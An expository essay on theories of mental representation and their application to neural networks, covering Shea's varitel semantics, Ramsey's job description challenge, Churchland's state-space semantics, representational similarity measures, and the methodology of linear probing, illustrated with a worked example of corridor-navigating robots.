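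Language has a kind of structure. Replacing "Fred" with "Ginger" in a set of sentences corresponds to replacing Fred with Ginger in the situations they describe, and Millikan counts this as an isomorphism of her sort. Shea denies that this makes sentences structural representations, as *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* explains. The way marks combine on a map is tied to a particular subject matter, because distances on the paper stand for distances on the ground. But predication, which joins "Mary" to "is tall", works the same way for any subject matter. One can therefore accept that sentences have parts and rules without accepting that they mirror anything.

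### Correlation or structure

Shea's own theory accepts exploited correlation and exploited structure as separate bases for content, which is part of the reason he calls it varitel semantics. Either one must help the system to perform its task functions, and so to produce some outcome robustly, in response to more than one kind of input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a plant that closes its flowers. If only a change in temperature makes it do so, the outcome isn't robust, but if a change in light does so too, it just about is. (Deliberate design can take the place of the history that a task function usually needs.)

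Systems that exploit different relations can still represent the same thing. For example, two rats might live in a laboratory where someone keeps moving the feeder. In the first rat, the place cells for the nest and the feeder activate each other when the feeder is close to the nest, and the rat uses such links to choose its routes. The second rat has a single neuron that fires when the feeder is close to the nest, and it uses this neuron to decide whether to make the trip. Both rats represent that the feeder is near the nest, but only the first does so through a structural correspondence. The first rat can also combine its links into longer routes, which the second can't do with its one neuron.

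Some critics think Shea's conditions are too easy to satisfy. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey had already made a similar complaint about indicators in general.

### Ramsey's job description challenge

Ramsey's job description challenge requires a theory that posits representations to show what they do as representations. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, introduces it with the example of a physiologist who says that kidneys use representations to filter blood. You could learn all about the hormones involved and still wonder why anyone would call the process representational. A theory of content doesn't automatically meet the challenge. Millikan, for example, holds that a flow of adrenaline represents situations that call for exertion, because its function is to ready the body for them. Ramsey replies that readying the body is no more representational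 than filtering blood.

His argument against indicators runs as follows:

1. A representation must explain behaviour by standing in for what it represents.
2. An indicator only relays causes. It enters a certain state when something happens in the world, and this sets off something else.
3. So indicators don't represent.

In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, Facchin illustrates the point with a gun. The position of the firing pin indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and designers include the pin for that reason, but we can explain how the gun fires without mentioning representation. Ramsey thinks structural representations are different, because a system can use an inner structure in place of an outer one, as a toy car uses a slit in place of the road. He also thinks theories based on neural networks mostly posit indicators. If he is right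 about both, those theories explain thinking without representations, even though their proponents constantly use the word "representation".

The first premise depends on what it means to stand in for something, and Morgan finds two meanings in the literature. For Andy Clark, a stand-in is something a system can work with while the thing itself is absent, as when someone on holiday in Rome counts the windows of their New York flat. The slit in the toy car isn't a stand-in in this sense, because it works only while the car is moving along the road. For Ramsey, it is enough that the stand-in shares the thing's structure and guides the system's dealings with it. By this definition even plants have stand-ins, since their internal clocks keep step with day and night and time their activities accordingly. Ramsey has agreed that these clocks may count as structural representations. (The clock of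 the Somalian cavefish wouldn't count, because the species has evolved in the dark for millions of years and its clock's 47-hour period matches nothing outside the fish.) Ramsey can keep the looser meaning and accept the plants, but then it is much less clear why indicators should fail to qualify.

He argues that indicators only relay causes, because a system can use one without using it as a representation. If you plant a tree where its shadow will keep you cool at a certain time of day, you use the way the shadow depends on the sun, but not to find out where the sun is. Morgan replies that this shows only that some uses of an indicator aren't representational. Dretske had in any case also required that the success of the resulting behaviour depend on the condition indicated. A defender of structural representation needs the same restriction, since the length of the shadow also corresponds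 in structure to the height of the sun.

Morgan goes further and argues that indicators and structural representations are the same thing. Fruit flies have neurons whose activity varies with temperature, and the activity levels fall in the same order as the temperatures, as in any measuring instrument. Maley similarly holds that structural representations are just analog ones, of which thermometers are a typical case. For Morgan, a dashboard oil light, which has only two states, is less discriminating than a fuel gauge but just as much a representation. Structural representations also need causal connections to what they represent. Ramsey suggested that what a rat's inner map represents depends on what the scientist is trying to explain, and Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite content before there were scientists. If we instead require that the map respond to the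 rat's surroundings and guide its behaviour, the account is again close to Dretske's theory. Nirshberg and Shapiro likewise find that indicators and structural representations differ only in degree.

Facchin reports a good reply from Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski. A thermostat contains a metal strip that gets longer as the room gets warmer. Suppose the strip still had a different length at each temperature, but in a jumbled order. The thermostat would work just as well, as long as each length triggered the right response. So the match between the order of the lengths and the order of the temperatures is real but unused, like the pattern in the regular bee code. Morgan has shown that every indicator has a structural correspondence with what it indicates, but not that the system exploits it.

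Facchin answers that indicators do exploit a correspondence in time. If the temperature passes through three values and the strip passes through the matching states in the wrong order, the thermostat will malfunction. This is true, but the order has no separate effect. A strip that is in the right state at every moment also goes through its states in the right order, so changing the order means putting the strip in a wrong state at some moment. With the rat's place cells, by contrast, changing the scale of one delay made the rat take the longer route while every correlation stayed perfect. This is a reason to distinguish correlation from structure, but not to deny that indicators represent, because the jumbled strip still guides the thermostat by its correlation with the temperature.

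### Whether structural representations pass the test

Facchin mainly argues that structural representations, the other side of Ramsey's contrast, fail the challenge just as he grants indicators do. He criticizes an account by Gładziejewski that sets four conditions, all of which an ordinary street map meets. The vehicle must share structure with its target, the system must use this structure to guide its actions, the vehicle must be able to work without causal contact with the target, and the system must be able to detect the vehicle's errors.

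Facchin argues that a fairly simple alarm does so too. In a certain building, fires give off heavy fumes that stay near the floor after the flames are out, too low for the smoke detector on the ceiling to sense. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the detector senses a fire and keeps the alarm ringing afterwards. A longer fire produces more fumes and more stored charge, so the alarm rings for about as long as the fumes last, although nothing in it is in contact with them. The engineer then adds a timer and a heat sensor, which let the alarm correct its own mistakes by shutting it off if the room never warmed up. Facchin concludes that the capacitor meets the four conditions, even though it is plainly just a battery.

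His case for exploitation rests on the same argument about order in time, but there is a better reason to think the alarm exploits the match between charge and fumes. More charge corresponds to more fumes, the charge runs down as the fumes clear, and the alarm rings for the right length of time because of this match. A defender of structural representations could therefore accept the capacitor as a very simple one. Facchin objects that the timer and the heat sensor leave the capacitor working exactly as before, so they can't have turned a battery into a representation. This counts against requiring error detection, and Facchin notes that Lee had already suggested in 2018 that the account could do without it. Without that requirement, the capacitor represented the fumes even before the timer and heat sensor were added.

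Facchin thinks this counts too many things as representations, since we can understand the alarm completely without treating any part of it as one. We can explain in electrical terms why it rings for ten minutes, but to explain why ten minutes is the right length we have to mention the fumes and the fact that the charge keeps pace with them. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski make accuracy central in a similar way. They argue that a structural representation has a genuine role because the system's success depends causally on how accurate the representation is. But Facchin points out that the same is true of the firing pin, since a gun becomes less reliable as the pin's position matches the trigger's less closely. So this argument can't favour structural representations over indicators. Nirshberg and Shapiro also find the two on a par in giving content a causal role.

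If they stand or fall together, we must either accept both or reject both. Rejecting both would put the challenge itself in doubt, because a test that nothing passes may be a bad test. Facchin replies that some other kind of representation may pass, such as the states that stand for numbers in a computation. Accepting both is more attractive, provided that some condition excludes the firing pin. Rupert has proposed that indicators represent when they belong to a system with distinctively cognitive processing, but Facchin objects, with some justification, that Rupert never says what makes processing distinctively cognitive. Shea's requirement of robustness is more definite. A gun that fires only when someone pulls the trigger seems to fail it, as does the plant with one cue. The Othello network would seem to pass, because it finds legal moves in many different positions. On Shea's account,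 a state in that network could represent a black disc on D3 merely by correlating with one, as long as the network uses the correlation to choose its moves.

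## The same content in differently built systems

If a network's internal state can represent a black disc just by correlating with one and guiding the choice of moves, then two networks that work very differently inside could represent the same board. A world with only four states is the easiest place to see how different the networks can be and how much of that difference a probe would detect.

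### Three codes for four positions

Imagine a corridor with four doors, numbered 0 to 3, and a charger at door 3. A robot starts at one of the doors, senses which one it is, and has to take the right number of steps to the charger. Three robots do this equally well, but each stores its position in its own way:

| Door | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
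| 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Robot A has one unit whose activation is the door's number. Robot B has one unit per door. Robot C has two units, a and b, and each door switches on a different combination of them.

Each robot also needs a readout that turns its state into a number of steps. Robot A subtracts its activation from 3. Robot B takes a weighted sum of its units, with weights 3, 2, 1 and 0. Robot C computes 3 − 3a − 2b + 4ab. All three take three steps from door 0, two from door 1, one from door 2 and none from door 3, so nobody could tell the codes apart by watching the robots. If training shaped each state to guide the robot from its door, then on both Millikan's and Shea's theories, the states (0, 0, 1, 0) in robot B and (0, 1) in robot C represent that the robot is at door 2.

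Only code A keeps the distances between doors. Its states for neighbouring doors are 1 apart, and its states for doors 0 and 3 are 3 apart. In code B any two states differ in two units, so every distance is √2, or about 1.41. In code C the states for doors 0 and 3, the two ends of the corridor, are only 1 apart, while the states for doors 0 and 1 are 1.41 apart.

### What a linear probe recovers

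Suppose a researcher fits a linear probe to predict the door number from each robot's activations. For code A the probe needs a weight of 1, and for code B it needs weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both fits are perfect, with an R² of 1. For code C the best weighted sum is

ŷ = 1 + a

which predicts 1, 2, 1 and 2 for the four doors. Its squared errors add up to 4, against 5 for always predicting the average of 1.5, so R² is 0.2. Yet a and b fix the door completely, and the formula 3a + 2b − 4ab gives its number exactly. The product ab is what a weighted sum can't supply. A nonlinear probe of the kind fitted to the Othello network can, because ReLU(a + b − 1) equals ab whenever both units are either 0 or 1.

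The low score for code C also depends on having the probe predict the door's number, which isn't linearly decodable from that code. The four states are the corners of a square, and a weighted sum can single out any one corner. So a linear probe that treats the doors as four categories, as the Othello probe treats the three states of a board square, would name every door correctly.

Code B, by contrast, gets a perfect score although its states are all equally far apart, because the probe has a separate weight for each door and can therefore assign it any number. The order in the probe's predictions came from the researcher's labels, and the probe would have fit just as well if the researcher had numbered the doors 2, 0, 3, 1 along the corridor.

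The researcher can expose this by fitting the probe on doors 0 to 2 only and then testing it on door 3. For code B, many sets of weights fit the three doors perfectly, so the fitting method needs a rule for choosing among them. A common choice is a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the error and does not penalise the constant. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the weights approach the smallest ones that still fit perfectly.

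For code A, the probe correctly predicts 3 for the missing door. For code B, the constant is 1 and the weights are −1, 0, 1 and 0. The last unit was never on during the fitting, so its weight stays at zero, and the prediction for door 3 is 1, the average of the doors used in the fitting. For code C, the constant is 0 and the weights are −1 and 2. These fit doors 0 to 2 exactly but put door 3 at −1, which is outside the corridor.

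Holding out a door is therefore a much better test than scoring all four, but passing it doesn't establish that the code keeps the distances, because linear readability and shared geometry can each occur without the other. For example, if we give robot A a second unit that is at 10 at the odd-numbered doors and 0 at the even ones, the probe gives it no weight and still predicts 3. But in the full activation space, door 0 is now five times as far from door 1 as from door 2.

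### A layout held in the connections

Robot B could still have a map of the corridor. Suppose each of its units is linked to the units for the neighbouring doors, and activity spreads one link per round. The robot could work out how far away the charger is by activating the unit for its own door and counting the rounds until unit 3 comes on. From door 0, activity passes through units 1 and 2 and reaches unit 3 in the third round. This is close to what Shea supposes the rat does with its place cells, and on his account such a robot exploits a structural correspondence between links and neighbouring doors.

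A second robot has the same four units but no links, and looks up the number of steps for each. On arriving at a given door, both robots have the same activations. Any probe fitted to those activations, linear or not, will give the same result for both, although only the first robot contains the layout of the corridor. The layout is in its weights, which a probe of activations doesn't measure. A researcher could find it by watching the activity spread or by changing the links. If the links ran 0–2–1–3 instead, the first robot, which counts rounds, would take one step from door 1 and stop short of the charger. The second robot has no links to change.

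### Churchland's state spaces

In the late 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed a theory that located a neural network's content in the distances between its activation patterns, the same distances that codes B and C lose. Each pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and on his view nearby points have similar meanings. A concept is a region of this space, and Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, describe it as having a prototype at its centre. The theory appealed to psychology partly because it could explain why people recognise a word faster after seeing a related one, and why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does.

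Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who called the theory state-space semantics, objected in 1992 that it can't compare two people's concepts. Your concept of a dog and mine are supposed to be similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. Since the dimensions of a space are supposed to stand for properties, our spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meanings. But the theory was supposed to explain when two things have the same meaning. Comparing two networks raises the same problem, since they may have different numbers of units, and nothing pairs a unit in one with a unit in the other.

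Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that nobody needs to match the dimensions. One can instead present the same m stimuli to both networks and compute, within each, the distance between every pair of activation vectors:

dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

This gives two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances, and the correlation between the lists measures how similar the two arrangements are. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging one of the spaces doesn't change the correlation, and the two networks can have any number of units.

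### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They compared the different input formats to the sense organs of different species. One format gave a network twelve readings of the light a sample reflected, each as a number between 0 and 1. Another wrote the same readings in binary, as 96 ones and zeros, and a third spread each reading over five units. A fourth gave the network only the three digits of the sample's place in the list, which carried information about colour because the list was in order of colour.

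For each format they trained five networks, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. The distances among hidden activations correlated above 0.87 between networks trained on the same format. Between networks trained on different formats they correlated above 0.8, though somewhat lower when one of the formats was list numbers. Much of this agreement between formats is less striking because the inputs were already correlated, almost perfectly for the first and third formats and at about 0.6 for the binary format with each of them. Only the list numbers were almost uncorrelated with the rest, which made them the hardest test of agreement between formats.

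The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using all 61 of the original light readings or a variant of the list numbers. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each format. The distances among hidden activations correlated at only 0.23 with the distances among the light readings, and at 0.33 with those among the list numbers, so these networks weren't simply copying their inputs. The training task had produced an arrangement that the inputs didn't have, and it did so in networks of different sizes.

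However, the correlation between networks trained on light readings and networks trained on list numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to the shorter training in the second experiment. If they are right, teaching networks the same five labels doesn't guarantee the same geometry. A moderate correlation is also easier to get than it seems. If two networks each group every colour into a tight clump, about a fifth of the 196,251 pairs of samples will be close together in both, however differently the clumps are placed. Part of the correlation therefore comes from the networks grouping the samples into the same colours.

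Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, cites work by Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task ended up with quite different arrangements. So the convergence Laakso and Cottrell found is possible, but it isn't a general law. They only needed to show that it was possible to answer the claim that no comparison between spaces could be made.

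### Similar brains and similar meanings

Churchland adopted the new measure in 1998 as a decisive answer to his critics. He now held that a point gets its content both from its position relative to the other contentful points and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, were not persuaded. They argued first that similarity of content, however measured, can't replace sameness of content. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If we know only that "is dead" expresses something similar to being dead, the sentence might be true when Nixon is merely in a coma. Explanations of action have the same problem. Someone who wants a diamond and believes that the ring in the window has one will try to get the ring, but not if the belief is only about something similar, such as a good imitation. Things are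 always similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which one. For example, a landscape with a tiger in it may look very much like the same landscape without one.

This counts against a theory that allows only similarity of content, never sameness, but Churchland's measure doesn't require such a theory. Shea points out that a correlation of exactly 1 would count as sameness, even if two separately trained networks hardly ever reach it.

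Fodor and Lepore's other, more damaging argument is that Laakso and Cottrell compare neural spaces, whose dimensions are units, whereas the original question was about semantic spaces, whose dimensions are properties that things are represented as having. A way to match brain states across brains of different sizes isn't yet a way to match meanings. For example, suppose you and I both classify rocks by hardness, colour and weight, but you also have a dimension for how alive a thing is, and you think rocks are livelier than turtles. We agree about rocks on the three dimensions we share, but Fodor and Lepore doubt that we have similar concepts of a rock. They add that even brain states may not carry over, because a pattern in a few neurons that makes a small animal flee might not do so when the same neurons are part of a larger brain.

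Shea replies that the rock example still treats each added unit as an added property, an idea Churchland had by then given up. In the thesis, which predates his account of exploited correspondence, Shea proposes that the vehicles in a layer are clusters of points, and that each cluster represents a property that its samples share and that is relevant to the network's task. Two networks can form the same clusters with different numbers of units. He concludes that two networks that learned the same task on the same samples have states with the same contents if they pass Laakso and Cottrell's test, but that networks can have such states without passing it.

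The robots support the second half of this. Over the four doors, the distances in codes A and C have a correlation of −0.63, and the correlation for codes A and B is undefined because the distances in code B don't vary. Yet all three robots represent the same four positions. If content depended on the whole arrangement, as Churchland proposed, they wouldn't. Rearranging a robot's states for the other doors would also change the meaning of its state for door 2, even if the robot went on using that state exactly as before, which is hard to accept.

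The claim of sufficiency depends mostly on the proviso. Without it, robot A would match a thermometer that reads 0 to 3 degrees, much as the four pebbles matched the island. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this result because they label every point with the stimulus that produced it, and so use its causal relation to the world, before they compare distances. Fodor and Lepore had made much the same point against Churchland. They asked why, if causal relations to red things give a dimension of redness its content, causal relations to dogs shouldn't do the same for the concept of a dog, whatever its position in a space.

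Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, raises a further problem about people with different histories. One person may know how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara while another has never heard of Guadalajara, and a theory of shared content has to cope with thousands of such differences. He argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations can't help Churchland solve this problem. According to Shea, he expects networks trained on different samples, or on the same samples in a different order, to end up with different arrangements. Order seems not to be a serious obstacle, because Laakso and Cottrell shuffled the samples throughout their second experiment and the networks still developed similar arrangements. But all their networks learned from the same collection of colours, so the experiments didn't test the effect of different experience.

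### Do large models converge?

The idea of comparing distances outlived the debate. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, brought a method of the same kind to neuroscience, where researchers face the problem of matching the units of a model with the channels of a brain recording. Machine-learning researchers have more often used centred kernel alignment, which The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls their de facto standard. A kernel is a table of how similar a network's activations are for each pair of inputs. In the linear version each entry is the inner product of two activation vectors, measured from their average. If K and L are the tables for two networks, the alignment is

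⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Such measures don't always agree. Codes A and B, for which Laakso and Cottrell's correlation is undefined, get an alignment of 0.58, and codes A and C get 0.14. Another family of measures scores how well linear regression can predict one system's activations from the other's, and the score depends on the direction. Code B predicts code A perfectly, but code A accounts for only a third of the variance in code B. A claim that two networks represent things alike should therefore specify the measure.

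In 2024 Huh and colleagues made a very ambitious claim of this sort, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that models are growing alike because all of them are approximating the same underlying reality. They measured kernel alignment between many models and found that it rose as the models got larger and better at standard benchmarks, across different architectures and even between image models and text models.

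Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that such measurements can show that models organise information in similar ways, but deny that this settles what the models represent. Two models that both mistake badly lit horses for dogs could be perfectly aligned whether their states represent dogs or "dogs or badly lit horses". The strange Othello endgames raised the same problem for covariation. Landau and Keren, like Shea, want to know how later parts of a model use such states to succeed at a task. They allow that Huh and colleagues might be claiming only that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, but object to treating alignment as evidence for a single reality that all capable models recover.

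Researchers have also questioned the measurements themselves. Landau and Keren report a 2026 paper in which Gröger and colleagues prove that larger models offer more opportunities for spurious agreement. This can happen with kernel alignment. Suppose two robots each have ten thousand units and assign every door a random pattern. With so many units, all pairs of random patterns are almost equally far apart, so both robots effectively have a scaled-up code B. Their alignment will be close to 1, although neither has learned anything about the corridor and their patterns are unrelated. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for the effect of size, many of the reported similarities disappeared.

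More modest, local forms of alignment remained after the correction, so Gröger and colleagues call their own view Aristotelian. Two maps would be aligned in this way if they showed the same villages near each other but arranged the regions differently. The models still converge somewhat, but much less than the original scores suggested, and similar training data alone might explain it.

Even a genuine match in geometry doesn't show how each system works. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers have wrongly inferred mechanisms from representational similarity analysis, and that this could explain why comparisons between primate vision and deep networks have had contradictory results.

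### The same picture from different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) looks for internal differences between networks that produce the same output. The study used small networks that take the coordinates of a point and return its colour, so that running a network over all the points draws a picture. These networks are unusually easy to inspect because each hidden unit's activations over all the points also form a picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used gradient descent, the standard training method, to make other networks draw the same images.

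The networks produced nearly identical outputs but had different internal representations. In the Picbreeder network for a skull, hidden units captured recognisable regularities such as the skull's left-right symmetry, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, such regularities were scattered over many units and mixed with unrelated ones, and changing a weight tended to distort the whole picture. The researchers call this a fractured entangled representation. They hypothesise that large models trained in the usual way also have it, and that it may harm the models' ability to generalise and to go on learning.

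The comparison covers a few small networks, each of which draws one picture. The two groups also differ in more than the training method, since the Picbreeder networks had drawn many other images before their last one. It is still a conjecture that language models are organised like the fractured skull. But the experiment shows that trained networks, like the invented robots, can match almost perfectly in output and still have very different internal organisation. The organisation also matters once something changes. If the corridor gained a fifth door, robot A could go on counting, whereas robot C has already used all four combinations of its two units.

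## What a successful probe shows

The two skull networks produced almost identical outputs, so a claim about what either one contains needs evidence from inside it. The same is true of claims about world models. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that a program could predict every board in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and that calling this a model of the game would be unhelpful. The paper defines a world model by what a simple probe can find in the activations, and adds conditions to exclude trivial findings.

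### Two routes from the world to a model

The definition starts with a world W and an observation function α, which turns each state of the world into an input in X. The network turns the input into an output in Y. If we cut the network at some layer, a first part f₁ carries inputs to activations in Z, and a second part f₂ carries activations to outputs. A world model M is a simplified image of the world, made of vectors, and two routes lead to it:

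W → X → Z → M (by α, then f₁, then g)

W → M (by φ)

Here g is the probe, and φ is whatever simplification the researcher has in mind. The activations contain the world model M if both routes always end at the same place, at least to a good approximation:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

In the Othello experiment, W consists of games, α writes down the moves, and f₁ is the layers up to where the researchers read the activations. Then φ replays the game and lists the state of all sixty-four squares, and g is the probe that predicts this list from the activations. Radford and colleagues found in 2017 that, in a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. There g reads that neuron's activation, and φ is a human reader's verdict.

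Both φ and g must come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. Otherwise anyone could pick a g and then define φ(w) as g(f₁(α(w))), and the two routes would always agree. The pebbles in Newman's example matched the island because of the same freedom to choose afterwards. For g, "simple" usually means linear. For φ, it often means only that a person can describe the function, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg admit is vague.

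Their definition of M only compares what the probe reads with the truth, one state at a time. It puts no condition on the distances between activations, although they call M a kind of homomorphic image of the world, which sounds like a claim about shared structure. Even the robot with one unit per door would therefore have a world model of its corridor. M also doesn't have to include the effects of actions or affect the output (they have a separate "causal" condition for the output).

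### Learned and emergent world models

A network can contain a world model that was already present in its input, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model learned only if no function of the same simple kind as the probe could read it directly from the input. A researcher can check this for a linear probe by fitting a second linear probe to the raw input. If the second probe does just as well, the first probe's success doesn't show that the network's first layers learned the world model.

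Part of the Othello board fails this test. Discs never leave the board, so a square is occupied if someone has played on it or it is one of the four that start full. Suppose the input has one unit for each combination of turn and square. Adding up the units for D3 then shows whether D3 is occupied, and a linear probe on the input can find every empty square. It can also find each disc's original colour, since the players alternate (apart from the occasional pass). Only the flips need more than a weighted sum. Averaged over a full game, nearly half of the squares are empty, so nearly half of a good probe's correct answers may concern facts that don't count as learned. The relevant score is therefore the probe's accuracy on discs that have changed colour.

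The first example that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give is text, where counts of which words occur together already carry some geography. Their second example is less obvious. In it, a world has n changing quantities, and the network sees a single number at each moment. A theorem of Floris Takens implies that, under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive observations are enough to form a diffeomorphic image of the full state, meaning one that can be smoothly deformed into the original and back. Anyone could therefore get such an image by writing the last few inputs side by side, so finding one in the activations of a network that had learned to predict the next number would be less extraordinary than it might look.

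A pendulum making small swings shows how this happens. Its state consists of a position x and a velocity v, and the network sees only positions. If the swing advances by an angle ω between observations, then

vₜ = ω(xₜ cos ω − xₜ₋₁) / sin ω

The velocity is a weighted sum of the last two positions, so a linear probe fitted to those two inputs would recover it perfectly, even though neither input contains it alone. In general, though, Takens's theorem guarantees only that a window of inputs is a smooth image of the system's state, and that image may be badly curved. If a linear probe fails on the window and succeeds on the activations, the network has at least straightened the image, which counts as learning by this definition.

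A world model can also be trivial because of the network's output. A network trained to sort reviews into pleased and displeased must distinguish the two before its last step, so it's no surprise to find that distinction in a late layer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model emergent if no simple function could compute it from the output. The Othello network's world model is less trivial by this standard, because the set of legal moves doesn't determine the colour of every disc.

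### Information and the input

The moves of an Othello game carry full information about the board, and this limits what any probe result can mean. Let S be the world state, X the input and Z the activations. Because Z depends on the world only through X,

I(S, Z) ≤ I(S, X)

Processing X cannot increase the information about S. In Othello, H(S|X) is 0, so I(S, X) is already at its maximum, H(S), and the activations can only keep this information or lose some of it.

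Pimentel and colleagues (2020) used this argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* against the usual way of probing language models for grammar. They argued that if a probe is supposed to measure information, researchers should use the most accurate one they can build, however complicated, because a weaker probe only underestimates the information present. But even the best possible probe could never find more about a sentence in a network's activations than the sentence itself contains. This is a strong objection to describing probe results as discoveries of information. A network could still make information easier to use, for example by turning a list of moves into activations from which a weighted sum can pick out the colour of D3.

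### Control tasks

A probe that is too flexible can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads a word's activations and says whether it is a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a tag at random and kept it wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. Nothing about English could have taught a network these tags. If a probe gets them right, they reasoned, it must have memorised them during its own fitting. They defined

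selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 95 per cent on the real tags and 90 on the random ones, while another scores 94 and 65. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 5 points for the first probe and 29 for the second. The second probe's result is much better evidence about the network, despite its slightly lower accuracy, because a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the network's representations. Hewitt and Liang found that on part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as nonlinear ones and more selective.

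The comparison between the two tasks isn't entirely fair, however. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has the same tag everywhere. Pimentel and colleagues objected that the best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for any new word. A probe could be bad at this and still good at working out grammar from context, or the reverse.

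*Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompts the language model itself to supply the tag, instead of fitting a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48 per cent on a control task with random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of the methods compared, although another test in the same paper had pointed the other way. The explanation offered is that a high score on random tags may reflect the network as well as the probe. If the probe alone were responsible, it should be able to learn the tags from any activations, but activations that clearly identify each word make it easier to attach a random tag to that word. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust a probe result, but it doesn't show that the network lacks the property.

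### Description length

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how much effort was needed to achieve it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring that effort in bits. Suppose Ann and Bob both have a network's activations, but only Ann knows the true labels, and she wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She could send a fitted probe and a list of corrections to its predictions, but a complicated probe would take many bits.

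Alternatively, she can send the labels in blocks. After each block, they both fit the same probe to everything Bob has received, and use its predictions to compress the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions cost almost nothing. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe fitted on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next block.

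Suppose there are four equally common labels, so each takes 2 bits to encode without a probe. At one layer of the network, the probe is useless until it has seen 100 examples and perfect afterwards, while at another it needs 10,000. Both probes reach perfect accuracy, but encoding the labels takes about 200 bits at the first layer and 20,000 at the second. Random tags of the kind Hewitt and Liang used also take many bits to encode, since nothing predicts the tag of a word that hasn't come up before. Voita and Titov tested their measure on the same tasks, with a nonlinear probe that had shown low selectivity.

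Description length is a more informative score than accuracy because it also accounts for the size of the probe or the number of examples the probe needs. But it can't show whether the model made the information easy to decode or whether it was already easy to decode from the input. For example, the pendulum's velocity would have a short description given the activations, but also given the last two positions.

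### Random features

A linear probe with a good score on held-out examples might seem safe from most of these worries. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that even this success can come for free. They replace the network with d random features, such as waves that run across the input in random directions with random frequencies. Suppose that the world state consists of k quantities, each of which is some weighted average over the whole family of such features. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, there is a linear probe on the d random features with a mean squared error of at most ε, provided that

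d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

K is a limit on the size of any one feature. R measures how large the weights in the averages have to be, and it is larger for quantities that depend on the input in a complicated way.

The proof works like an opinion poll. The exact value of a quantity is an average over infinitely many features, and a random sample of d features estimates it with a squared error of at most K²R²/d. Adding this up over the k quantities, and allowing for an unlucky sample, gives the bound. If K and R are both 1, then 2,000 random features are enough to read off one quantity with a squared error of 0.01 in at least 95 samples out of 100, even though only the probe has been trained.

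The bound shows only that suitable weights exist. A researcher still has to find them from limited data, and real networks may have too few units at a given layer. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a probe can recover from an untrained network, and Kutluozen and colleagues ran several.

They also give a stricter definition of what people often take a linear probe to have found. A network has a linear world model of some factors, in their sense, if its activations are a linear function of those factors plus a small remainder:

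x = Ws + μ + e

Here x is the vector of activations, s holds the factors and μ is constant. The remainder e must be uncorrelated with s and have little variance compared with Ws. These conditions require much more than that s can be read from x. Picture the states of a world with two factors as points on a square sheet. A network could lay the sheet flat in its space of activations or bend it into a saddle. A linear probe works much like someone looking straight down at the sheet, who reads the same two coordinates in either case.

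### Three tests of the activations

To tell these cases apart, Kutluozen and colleagues turn the probe around and predict the activations from the factors. If x̂ is the best linear prediction, the reverse R-squared is

R²ᵣₑᵥ = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

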